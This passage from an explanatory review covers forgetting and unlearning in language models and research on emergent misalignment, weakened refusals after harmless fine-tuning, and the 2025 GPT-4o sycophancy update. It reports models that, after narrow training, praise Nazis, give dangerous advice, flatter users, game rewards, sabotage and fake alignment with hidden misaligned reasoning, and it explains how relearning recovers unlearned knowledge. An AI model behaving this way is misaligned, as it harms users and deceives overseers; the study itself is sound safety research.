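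Both models would then always be right, but supervised fine-tuning would have changed the model's distribution of answers much more than reinforcement learning. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one would be log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, after reinforcement learning and log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, after supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of distance, measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. The best version swaps the roles of the old and new models in the calculation. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image model and 71% in language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. The researchers don't know why the distance matters so much, and they did not test the largest models.

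Supervised fine-tuning can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if its examples are close to what the model already does. In the image model, examples chosen to minimise this distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's results. A developer could therefore reduce forgetting by sampling several answers from the model itself, discarding the wrong ones and training on the rest.

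Direct preference optimisation seems to be an exception to this account. It uses stored pairs of answers instead of fresh ones from the model, yet in the *CapTrack* tests it caused only about a fifth of the losses of supervised fine-tuning. SimPO, a related method that also uses stored pairs, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning when Shenfeld and colleagues tested it. The likely reason for the difference is that direct preference optimisation compares the model with its starting version throughout training, which discourages large changes, and SimPO doesn't. Direct preference optimisation may also have taught the models less about law and medicine.

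Reinforcement learning can also damage old abilities. When Thede and colleagues used it to train mid-sized models on legal data, the average loss of ability was similar to that from direct preference optimisation, but some models got noticeably worse at tasks such as keeping to a format, using tools or staying consistent through a long conversation.

It also needs much more computation, because the model has to write many answers for each update, and it needs a reliable way to score them. It can strengthen only answers that the model already gives sometimes. A model that has never read about a newly discovered side effect of warfarin will hardly ever mention it, so there is almost nothing to reward. To teach the model that fact, a developer has to train it on new text and use replay to protect its old abilities.

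## Is a lost ability gone or only hidden?

When further training lowers a model's score on old material, the weights may have lost the information, or they may still hold it but the model no longer uses it to answer. Developers can tell the difference by retraining the model briefly and checking whether the ability returns sooner than it would in a model that never had it. In most experiments so far, much of the ability that seemed lost came back. This helps people who want to restore an old ability, but it is a problem for people who want to remove information.

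### Why a low score settles little

To answer a question, a model needs the relevant knowledge and the habit of applying it to questions of that kind. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this habit task alignment and write

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

Multiplying the two would fit better than adding them, since a model that lacks either one gets nothing right. A benchmark measures only the result, so a score of zero doesn't show which one is missing.

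Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tried to make Yi-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, forget 100 batches of documents, one after another. They trained it on random labels in place of the correct ones. Accuracy on the documents fell from 78.9% to 0.1% at a low learning rate, and to 0.0% at a rate six times higher. After brief retraining on the same documents, the low-rate model scored 80.8% and the high-rate model 4.3%.

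After the retraining, though, the second model also scored just 2.8% on text it was meant to keep, down from 65.5%, so the harsher training had broken the whole model rather than removing only the documents.

### The relearning test

If a model regains an ability after 100 training steps, it may have had the ability all along or may have learned it fast, so a quick recovery is weak evidence by itself. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, name the lack of a baseline for how fast a model would learn the ability from scratch as the main problem with measuring relearning speed.

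A control model that never had the ability can supply a baseline for how fast it is learned. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned the models in six ways to stop writing twists. They then trained these models to write twists again, alongside a control pretrained without twists. After 30 steps, 44% to 88% of the fine-tuned models' stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. The test has to be short, because after 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81%.

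These percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories. Four of the six fine-tuned models were also still writing twists fairly often before retraining began. The loss is better evidence because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

Deeb and Roger avoid the need for a control by retraining the model on some of the lost facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from the first set. If a model has lost the dates of many historical events, for example, a tester can reteach it four fifths of the dates and ask for the rest. Any correct answers beyond lucky guesses must come from information that was in the weights before retraining.

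The test is more convincing when the ability returns than when it doesn't. If it doesn't return, the knowledge may be gone, or the tester may have used the wrong examples or stopped too early.

### How much ordinary forgetting is shallow?

A different prompt can sometimes restore an ability that a language model seemed to have lost. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found this in work first released in 2023, which Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) cite in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*.

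Jain and colleagues looked inside small models to see what fine-tuning had changed. They pretrained one to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model appears to have kept counting *a* and learned to add one. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 of its neurons, it counted *a* well again. They call a small change on top of an intact ability a "wrapper". The result was clearest at low learning rates, and higher rates sometimes changed the underlying computation too.

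Zheng and colleagues measured how much knowledge survives under a wrapper of this kind. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At each stage, they also retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The copy made after those 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the one made at the end of the training scored 96%. The copies could not have inferred one invented person's details from another's, so almost all of the facts were still in the weights.

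Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed during the new training raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, twice that of the best other method tested without old data. But Han and colleagues found that doing the same with a model they trained on Korean made it forget more and learn less well.

Palit and colleagues explain how a model can suddenly fail to recall so many facts without losing them. They also used invented people, but drew the new people's home towns, employers and other details from only half of the possible answers. The model's recall of old facts with answers in the other half collapsed. It then partly recovered, although the model never saw those facts again, and finally began a slow decline. A test just after the collapse would have suggested a much greater loss than one a little later.

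The researchers split the change in the model's output scores for each old fact into two parts:

change in scores = average change for all old facts of that kind + change specific to this fact

Suppose that in sentences about drugs, the model gives "bleeding" a score of 8 and "loss" a score of 5 after the words "the risk of". Training on legal contracts then adds 4 to the score of "loss" in every such sentence. "Loss" now scores higher than "bleeding", 9 to 8, and the model's knowledge of many drugs' side effects seems to be gone. Subtracting 4 from the score of "loss" in all these sentences restores the original answers. If training instead changed the scores only in the warfarin sentence, no correction shared across sentences will repair it.

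When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained. The decline came from changes specific to each fact, which built up as training continued. On this account, a model can recover from suddenly losing access to many facts, but not from the gradual loss of individual ones.

They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on new facts. When the new facts were random details about invented people, the model partly recovered the old facts during the same training. When the new facts were about real products, whose manufacturer can sometimes be guessed from the product type, the model kept losing the old ones. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction did nothing. The edit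 also made the model lose some of the new facts, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

### Repairing a model without retraining it

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, propose a repair that needs no training data, only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. They subtract the old weights from the new ones and use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split the difference in each matrix into separate patterns of change, ranked by strength. Their assumption is that the strong patterns carry the new skill and the weak ones are mostly noise that damages other abilities. The repair keeps only the strong patterns:

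repaired weights = original weights + strong part of the change

For a square matrix, a pattern counts as strong if it exceeds about 2.86 times the median strength.

They fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on seven tasks each and ran the 14 resulting models on nine other tests. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three percentage points and raised 55 by at least as much. On average, the repair recovered 80.9% of the losses. It also kept 73.1% of the gains on other tests and 97.3% of the accuracy on the new task. In the worst case, training on medical questions cut a model's score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair recovered about 88% of that loss.

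The repair puts back part of the original weights, so these figures don't show that 80.9% of the lost ability was still present in the damaged models. Restoring all of the original weights would recover all of the old abilities but lose the new skill, whereas the repair keeps most of it. Blending the old and new weights recovered 76.3% of the losses but kept only 55.8% of the gains.

The repair is also nearly the opposite of the edit by Palit and colleagues, which removes the *strongest* pattern from each matrix. Both can work because the new data differ. When a model memorises arbitrary facts, the strongest pattern early in training may mainly push the model towards the new answers, but when it trains on reasoning and reading tasks, that pattern may carry a useful skill. Neither result gives a general rule for where the damage is.

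Han and colleagues had much less success. They had traced much of the forgetting caused by Korean text to the output embeddings of rarely used tokens, so they tried to undo the drift those embeddings shared. At the best setting, this reversed 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting in three models. Removing the shared drift completely made the models worse at Korean, and left one worse than it had been before training on any Korean text.

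The reason seems to be that other changes in the same embeddings had compensated for the drift. Removing those changes instead raised forgetting to 1.6–2.4 times its previous level. In a related experiment, resetting the drifted embeddings to their original values increased forgetting by 12% to 69%, and the harm grew as training went on. Abro and Tahir avoided this problem, perhaps because they edited matrices throughout the model and their English tasks needed little new vocabulary.

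Although the edits failed, the old knowledge may still have been in the model, and brief retraining might have brought it back. The failures show that knowing where damage occurred is not enough to undo it, and that preventing this kind of forgetting is much easier than repairing it.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning is a deliberate attempt to make a model forget particular material, such as someone's personal data, a copyrighted novel or dangerous knowledge. The developer wants the model to behave as if it had never trained on that material.

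*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, divides methods into those that change the model's weights and those that alter only its input, activations or output while it runs. Methods of the second kind preserve general ability well, but the information they target may remain inside the model.

Methods that change the weights commonly minimise a loss such as

total loss = −(loss on text to forget) + λ × (loss on text to keep)

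The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the unwanted text less probable. The second term, weighted by λ, is replay, which protects everything else. The first term has no lower limit because a model can always get worse at predicting a text, so too much of this training can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation, a popular alternative, uses a term that levels off once the text is much less probable than in the original model. Other methods scramble the model's activations on the unwanted subject or train it on false answers.

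Ideally, a developer would compare the resulting model with one trained without the unwanted text, but unlearning is meant to avoid training that second model. Researchers therefore usually check that accuracy has fallen on the text to forget and held up on the text to keep. Some also use a membership test, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. This test can be badly misleading. In the Yi-6B model that Xu and colleagues broke, the membership score after retraining was 69.5, close to the original 70.8, although the model could hardly predict the documents any more.

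Deeb and Roger offer a stricter definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly unlearned the date should end up with weights that are not predictably different. In mathematical terms,

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the correct answer, *U*(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they use retraining on separate facts as an approximation.

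### Does unlearned knowledge come back?

Deeb and Roger applied several unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained it on some of the removed facts and tested it on the others. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Guessing inflates this rate, since even a model that knew nothing would get some multiple-choice questions right. But in later experiments with the same kind of test, scores also returned close to their original level.

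The results of Xu and colleagues (2026) also suggest that a lost ability may be only hidden. After a single request to forget some documents, retraining restored accuracy to within a few points of its original level under all six main unlearning methods. In their main experiments, retraining on just 10% of the removed material was enough to restore performance. This is weaker evidence than a test on separate facts, because the model may have partly learned the documents anew during retraining.

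They also found a case of forgetting that was "seemingly irreversible" and fairly well targeted. Accuracy on the unwanted documents fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to only 31.5%. But accuracy on the text they wanted to keep remained 12 points below its original level. They also left the unwanted documents out of the retraining, which makes recovery harder.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the best result for lasting removal. It uses Deeb and Roger's test on an 8-billion-parameter model to compare an established method, which scrambles activations, with a combination of newer ones. The table shows accuracy on facts left out of the retraining, where guessing would score about 25%.

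| Subject | Original model | Established method: after unlearning | Established method: after retraining | New combination: after unlearning | New combination: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The new combination also did far less damage to the models' general knowledge. On a broad knowledge exam, the original model scored 65.1%, models treated with the new combination scored about 64%, and models treated with the established method scored between 45.5% and 56.8%.

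Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and are common to many facts. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along these, and retraining on any related facts pushes them back. In a simplified analysis, the share of the change that retraining undoes along one direction is

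recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σ² *T*)

where σ² is the variation along that direction, *T* the number of retraining steps and *c* a constant. If retraining undoes 90% of the change along a dominant direction, it undoes only about 21% along one with a tenth of the variation. The new method therefore concentrates its changes in the minor directions. It needed help from an earlier technique, though. Without it, the score on dates after retraining was 49.5%, hardly better than the 51.5% for the underlying method alone.

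This is progress, and similar improvements appeared in two other models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Other approaches might still recover more of the lost ability. Xiao and colleagues mainly tested retraining, and they leave cleverly worded prompts and model compression to future work.

Another option is to train a new network to imitate the unlearned one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that a model that had the knowledge could still relearn it quickly after being trained to match the behaviour of one that never had it. A fresh network trained only on an unlearned model's outputs resisted relearning much better, because its weights had never held the knowledge and it could learn only whatever remained in those outputs. This takes much more training than editing the old model, and the benefit depends on how well the first model had separated what to forget from what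 to keep.

### What users and regulators can expect

If a pharmacist's chatbot stops answering questions about warfarin after an update, the company has a good chance of restoring the answers without training the model from scratch. It can briefly retrain the model on other drug questions or, if it kept the old weights, use them to repair the new ones. This is a good reason for anyone who runs an open model to save a copy before fine-tuning it. Users of a commercial chatbot can only reword the question, paste in the facts or ask the company for a fix.

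An author or regulator who demands removal faces the reverse problem. A chatbot that no longer quotes a novel may still hold much of it in its weights. If the company keeps the weights private, stopping the quotations may be enough for an author who mainly wants to prevent copying, but it doesn't meet a demand that the model no longer contain the novel. If the company has released the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the company can't control whether it quotes the novel again.

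Training a new model without the material remains the surest remedy, and models trained on filtered data also resisted retraining better than unlearned ones. A regulator who accepts unlearning as a cheaper substitute could ask the company to retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on others. The test facts should come from the original pretraining data, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts added later by fine-tuning are easier to remove. Testing on those could make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is.

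## Can a small set of new examples change unrelated behaviour?

Further training can change how a model behaves even when the model keeps most of its skills. In some experiments, a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of one bad habit also gave harmful answers about subjects the examples never mentioned. The effect is strong in a few models and barely measurable in many others. Harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals. Changing the rewards used in training can alter a deployed chatbot's manner, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

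### Insecure code and harmful advice

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an experiment first released in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer programming requests with insecure code, which an attacker could exploit. The users in the examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterwards, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

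Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with 6,000 coding examples, 600 of which they kept back for checking. They note that the original study, by Betley and colleagues, found misaligned answers 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. This is a fairer estimate than the 20% it found on eight questions picked because the answers were interesting.

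Betley and colleagues also trained models on two other sets: secure code, and the same insecure answers paired with requests that gave a good reason for wanting them, such as a class on computer security. Neither set caused broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the second set and worded their questions like the training requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was near zero with plain questions, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3% even when the questions resembled the training requests.

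Most open models are much less affected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports that Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine of them on insecure code, which raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. Asking for answers in a structured data format doubled that rate. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models in two runs each, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times.

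In the runs where misalignment appeared, it came late in training. On average, the models had already learned 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before it showed, so stopping early would have avoided the misalignment with little loss of coding skill. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints were unavailable, a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the new skill.

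Insecure code may simply be a weak trigger. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 training sets and measured eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception and discrimination. They express each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise in deceptive answers from 50% to 75% therefore counts as 0.5. The average rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions rounded to zero after training on insecure code and was 18% after training on wrong financial advice. Insecure code had still shifted discrimination by 0.18, which the eight questions did not capture. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misconduct may be lost skill.

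### A bad character or weakened safety training?

One explanation is that the model infers a general character from the examples. Pretraining has taught it how helpful, careless and malicious people write, and it may fit the new examples by making a malicious writer more likely in every context. Suppose the odds against a malicious assistant start at a million to one, and such an assistant is twice as likely as a helpful one to add an unrequested security hole. After 20 examples with such holes, the odds are about even, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. But a helpful teacher would write the same code for a security class, so in that setting the examples aren't evidence about character and the odds don't change. Training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the calculation shows why the reason given in the request could matter so much.

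Some models have produced descriptions of such a character. Qureshi, who interviewed Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, writes that when OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model's written reasoning included a reference to adopting a "bad boy persona". A model's description of itself is weak evidence about what happens inside it, but this one is consistent with the model having adopted such a character.

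The rival explanation, which Giordani (2025) argues for in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier safety training and brings back the base model's behaviour rather than creating new behaviour. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the ordinary assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. The base model and the fine-tuned assistant assigned similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer, while the ordinary assistant assigned it a much lower one.

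Erosion would produce that resemblance, but a newly learned bad character would also make harmful answers more likely. Giordani also found that the insecure examples and their teaching versions push the ordinary assistant's weights in different, often opposite, directions, although the code is the same. This finding is consistent with both explanations, since the reason for the request could affect either the inferred character or the safety training.

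### Telling the explanations apart

Base models have had no safety training, so if insecure code made models worse only by eroding that training, it should make a base model no worse than secure code does. Schreiber and Goldstein's results include two base models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, that became significantly worse in one run out of two. This suggests that the models learned something new, but the evidence is weak because the effect was not consistent between runs. Across their models, those that behaved better at the start also worsened more. That is consistent with erosion, but it might only mean that some models are more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

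Safety training can still work in most settings after a model is fine-tuned on insecure code. This is hard to explain if the safety training has simply worn away, because the damage should also show on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to plain questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when they told the model to format its answers like code. Fine-tuning a fully misaligned model on 10,000 helpful conversations left a weaker version of the same pattern, with 0.41% of answers misaligned under the formatting instructions and about a tenth of that without them.

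The idea that the model takes on a single evil character doesn't fit the evidence well either. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 chat prompts lay from the training examples. After fine-tuning, models gave their most harmful answers to the closest prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always falls as distance grows. When the researchers instead told models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, so the contrast is less clear than the averages suggest. Putting the same training content in another format roughly halved the misalignment.

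Different training sets also lead to different kinds of misconduct. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on wrong advice made them recommend harmful things. If the models were simply returning to the base model's habits, their misconduct should look much the same whatever the examples were.

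Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and code, so nobody has properly tested the explanations against each other. A decisive experiment would fine-tune a base model and its safety-trained version on the same examples, ask both the same questions, and check whether the safety-trained one ends up behaving worse than the base model ever did. For now, the evidence best fits a middle position, in which the model learns bad behaviour that spreads most easily to situations resembling the training examples.

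### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

Erosion better explains a different effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on popular public datasets of ordinary instructions. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows how many replies received the worst score.

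| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

These models complied more often when users asked for something harmful, but they did not start volunteering harmful ideas. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made them refuse even less often. Mixing 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of complying with harmful requests from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 did no better, and the rate stayed well above the original 5.5%.

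This kind of change can happen without much loss of skill. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning made Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, more likely to comply with harmful requests. Its compliance rate rose by 53 percentage points in one test, while its score on a reasoning test fell by only 5 points.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a small set of new examples can weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and depends on a small share of the parameters. Ordinary instruction data contain few refusals, so training on them favours openings that start to answer. As a rough illustration, if a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time and training lowers the log-odds of that opening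 by 3, refusals fall to about 49%. A model that refused 99.99% of the time would still refuse 99.8% of the time after the same shift. Such differences in initial refusal rates could be one reason why Qi and colleagues found that some categories, such as fraud and malware, were consistently more vulnerable than others.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) attributes the damage to overlap between the fine-tuning updates and the parameters that safe behaviour is most sensitive to. In two small models, a score for this overlap distinguished dangerous training sets from safe ones when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), refusals weakened to a similar degree whether the training examples were chosen for the most conflict with safety training, the least conflict, or at random. This is evidence against the common explanation that a few harmless-looking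 but conflicting examples cause the damage, and it suggests that weeding out the worst examples may not help. The paper concludes that the model can still represent a request as harmful, but that fine-tuning disrupts the step from there to a refusal. If so, fine-tuning has not erased the refusals, and brief retraining should bring many of them back.

### Learning to cheat

Reinforcement learning can also spread bad behaviour. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to earn high scores on real coding tasks without doing what the developers wanted. The model then became misaligned on six tests that had little to do with earning those scores, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to share its developers' aims. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an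 agent. In 40% to 80% of the misaligned responses, the reasoning was misaligned but the final answer was acceptable, so checking only the answers would have missed them.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the spread was much smaller when they told the model in the training prompt that gaming the reward was allowed. Like the teaching version of the insecure code, this *inoculation prompting* gives the model an innocent explanation for what it is learning. Dubiński and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that requested wrong answers. When they reused that prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The second case is closer to reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own output.

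Training for capability may also shift a model towards doing what its grader prefers. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes testing several checkpoints from a training run of its reasoning model o3. It trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and the law requires another, and a second copy on documents with the styles swapped. Later checkpoints chose the grader's preferred style more often.

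### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a deployed chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began rolling out on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This eagerness to please is usually called sycophancy.

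OpenAI had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked useful on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9 (these numbers are invented). If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the main reward counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The change in weighting alone is enough to favour the flattering answer, even if nobody intended to reward flattery.

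OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But that trial, much like the new reward, could favour flattery, since people who enjoy being flattered will rate it well. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good. It later said this was the wrong decision.

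The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try updates early. It had not announced this update in advance, so it also promised to announce even subtle ones and explain their known limitations.

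This account comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The effect appeared in all kinds of conversation, but this is less surprising than emergent misalignment because users' ratings also apply to all kinds of conversation.

### How often does this happen in ordinary updates?

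A second case from OpenAI shows a habit spreading beyond the setting where training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so a mention was about 78 times as likely there as elsewhere. A feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI switched off the personality and removed the reward. The habit was harmless, but it grew over several model generations before anyone traced its source.

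Nobody has published how often such changes happen in commercial updates. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and it withdrew the one from April 2025. Five updates are too few to estimate a rate, and counting withdrawn updates misses any change that nobody noticed.

Studies of open models can't fill the gap. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines publicly shared fine-tuned models, but its sample deliberately includes some that their makers built to be unsafe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety scores varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup, so even a representative sample would give an unstable estimate.

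The experiments suggest that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals more often than it causes broad misalignment. It weakened refusals in every combination that Qi and colleagues tried. It seems to cause broad misalignment only rarely, since the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on harmless answers barely changed. The two newest models in that study changed least when trained on the harmful sets, by an average of 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. But the adapter used to train the Qwen model may have had less influence because it left an important part of most layers untouched.

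Commercial training sets are also far larger and more varied than the ones in these experiments, so a few bad examples would be diluted. Dubiński and colleagues found that dilution can hide misaligned behaviour instead of removing it. Models trained on data containing only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when the instructions resembled the coding examples. A developer who tests an update only with ordinary questions could therefore see no change.

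## Do deployed models get worse over time, and how can anyone tell?

Updates make some answers worse, often while the average score rises. But a worse answer doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability, because companies also change the instructions, filters and servers used with it. The best-known evidence of decline, from 2023, mostly showed changes in how a model formatted its answers and whether it wrote out its reasoning.

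### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In 2023, OpenAI offered developers dated versions, or snapshots, of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June snapshots the same questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The table shows some of the GPT-4 results.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
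| Counting "happy" numbers in a short range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| US medical licensing exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Code that runs and passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers in exactly the format requested | 99.5% | 0.5% |

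A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1. Thirteen is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime numbers, but the share of its code that worked as delivered fell from 22% to 2%.

Chance can't explain differences this large. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion survey between March and June. When the researchers ran the same snapshot twice, only 2.8% of answers changed in one case and 7.0% in the other.

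Chen and colleagues suspect that many of GPT-4's changes happened because it followed instructions less closely. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the June version still used the brackets but capitalised the word. The prompts for the number tasks told the model to think step by step. The March version wrote out its working, while the June version usually gave only an answer, and GPT-4's average reply about a prime number shrank from 638 characters to 4.

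### Changed habits or lost ability?

An early version of the study covered only four tasks, and many people took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study contained no evidence of lost ability.

Chen and colleagues' clearest example is code. The June version of GPT-4 added marks that chat windows use to display code neatly, and these stopped the code from running. When the researchers later removed the extra text, the June version solved more problems than the March one. GPT-4 had become better at these programming tasks, although software that ran its answers directly would have stopped working.

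The early version of the study also used only prime numbers, so "prime" was always the correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". When Chen and colleagues then added composites to their test, the June version labeled about 99% of all the numbers composite, which gives a score close to 50% on an evenly split test.

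But the March version's 84% is too high for a model that always guesses "prime". The difference is probably due to the tests using different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, while more than half of the composites in a random sample are even, and the March version could recognise those as composite.

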